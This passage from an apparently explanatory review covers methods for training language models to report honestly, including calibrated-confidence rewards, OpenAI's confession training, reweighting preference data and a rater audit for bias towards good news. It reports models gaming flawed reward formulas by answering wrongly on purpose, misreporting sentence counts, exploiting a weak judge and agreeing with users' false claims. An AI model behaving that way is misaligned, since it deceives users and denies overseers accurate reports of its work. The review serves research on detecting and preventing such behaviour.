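Rewarding only completeness causes the opposite problem. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Eat Your Precision* that it produced longer answers with more false or unnecessary content. When the researchers also required each part of an answer to be correct and necessary, the win rate against the original model rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on one medical test.

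Another untested proposal is for developers to require work reports to answer fixed questions, such as whether the agent ran the tests and how many failed. An agent that wrote only "I made several improvements" would lose points for leaving out the answers.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model has less reason to be vague if it can safely make a doubtful claim and say how doubtful it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, from 0 to 1, and rewarded it by

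reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to measure how well stated probabilities match results.

If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is highest, at p², when its stated confidence q equals p. A model that is 60% sure earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% confidence and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. A refusal counts as a wrong answer given with zero confidence and earns zero, so even a claim with a 30% chance of being true earns more, averaging 0.09 when stated with 30% confidence. The model therefore gains by making its best guess and stating its honest confidence.

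Damani and colleagues compared this method with training that rewarded only correct answers. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with this method, compared with 0.37 for the other, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46.

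*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same formula by averaging a reward like Kalai's over all values of the threshold t.

Small changes to the formula can bring evasion back. If a developer doubles the squared penalty, an honest answer earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below one half. The model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model with the doubled penalty, its accuracy fell from 21% to about 10% on one set of hard questions and almost to zero on a set of mathematics problems. Models trained with flawed formulas sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

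These experiments used questions with known answers. If raters judged the answers instead, the model would learn to predict their approval. If they accepted a certain false claim 70% of the time, the model would get the highest reward by stating 70% confidence in it, even if it had enough information to identify the claim as false. Leaving out claims marked "cannot verify" would reduce this problem, but only if raters used that option whenever they couldn't tell whether a claim was true.

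### Training models to confess

Developers can also reward honesty in a separate message. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that wrote a report after its main answer. In this "confession", the model listed the instructions it should have followed, judged whether it had followed each one and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the main answer.

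In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. This figure depends partly on how often the model broke instructions, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. OpenAI also trained a model against a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more honest.

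OpenAI thinks this happened because admitting a fault is easier than inventing a convincing story. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation that compares confessions to an anonymous tip line, where a model can earn a reward for reporting its own bad behaviour and still keep the reward that behaviour earned. If a developer later used confessions to punish the main answers, the model would have a reason to stop confessing. Honesty may also stop being easier for models that get better at inventing evidence, as Wen's models did.

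Confession training does nothing to make the main answer truthful, unlike the truth-prompted reward model of Sharma and colleagues. An agent trained to confess could still falsely tell the developer "All tests passed", so someone would have to read the confession too. Confessions would also miss honest errors. According to OpenAI, almost all the violations the model failed to confess came from genuine confusion.

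### Reweighting data by whether the user is right

Developers can also change how much each existing comparison counts in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest sorting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, then checking and reweighting the groups. They worry that if most users in a dataset are right, raters who sensibly reward agreement may teach a model that agreement is always good.

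A hypothetical example shows how reweighting could help. Suppose users are right in 90% of comparisons and wrong in 10%. The answer that agrees with the user wins 70% of the time when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong, so it wins 67% of comparisons overall. If the two groups counted equally, it would win 55%. For a reward model that couldn't tell valid claims from invalid ones, the advantage of agreement would fall from about 0.71 to 0.20 in log-odds.

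Giving more weight to comparisons in which the user is wrong helps only if raters favour correction in them. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement even with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, so the extra weight would make the problem worse. The developer would have to give extra weight only to comparisons in which the correction won. If undeserved agreement won 58% of the time, for example, each win for the correction would have to count about 1.4 times as much to produce an even split. This would override the raters and rely heavily on the validity labels.

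Reweighting by validity is an untested proposal. Blank and colleagues found that removing suspicious pairs did little to stop their model from giving in to users, which is a reason for caution, though the result may differ with human preference data.

### An audit for a lean towards good news

Sorting comparisons by the user's claim can miss false good news about something the user never mentioned. An audit could test for this directly by giving raters 200 false claims of good news and 200 matched false claims of bad news. For example, "Both tests passed" when both had failed could be matched with "Both tests failed" when both had passed. The developer should match the claims' style and control raters' expectations, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

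Suppose raters accept 46% of the false good news and 30% of the false bad news. The gap is 16 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 25 points. If raters treated good and bad news alike, a gap this large in either direction would appear in only about one audit in 1,000. These raters therefore lean towards good news.

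For the small model, raters detect 54% of false good news and 70% of false bad news. Reporting only the overall detection rate of 62% would hide this difference.

Adding true claims would help explain the gap. If raters accepted 86% of true good news and 70% of true bad news, true claims would show the same 16-point gap as false ones. Raters would then be equally good at telling true from false for both kinds of news, but more willing to believe good news. If they accepted true good news and true bad news equally often, they would be worse at telling true from false when the news was good.

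The standard error assumes 400 independent judgements. If 20 raters each judged 20 claims, the developer should calculate the gap for each rater and see how much it varies between raters. At three minutes per claim, the audit would take 20 hours of rater time. The audit can't measure k, because measuring k requires raters who know that a claim is false.

### Comparing the protocols

| Protocol | Effect on d, c or k | Main cost | Tested on human raters? |
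|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Raise d by revealing the outcome | Delay, or a simulator that has the facts | Partly: 200 people rated assistants before and after learning the result, but simulated ratings trained the assistants |
| Separate truth question with "cannot verify" | Removes the reward that a high c gives unchecked claims | More questions for raters, and a risk of vague answers | Untested proposal in this form |
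| Rewards for calibrated confidence | None directly, since known answers replace ratings | Questions with known answers | No |
| Confession training | None, since it scores honesty separately | A second output and a judge to score it | No, an AI judge scored the confessions |
| Bonuses on planted items | Raise d through greater effort, and reduce guessing | Items with known answers, and bonus payments | Yes, for objective labelling and general preferences; untested for comforting falsehoods |
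| Reweighting by validity | Offsets c and k in existing data | A validity label for every claim | Untested proposal |
| Matched-news audit | Measures d separately for good and bad news | About 20 hours of rater time | Untested proposal |
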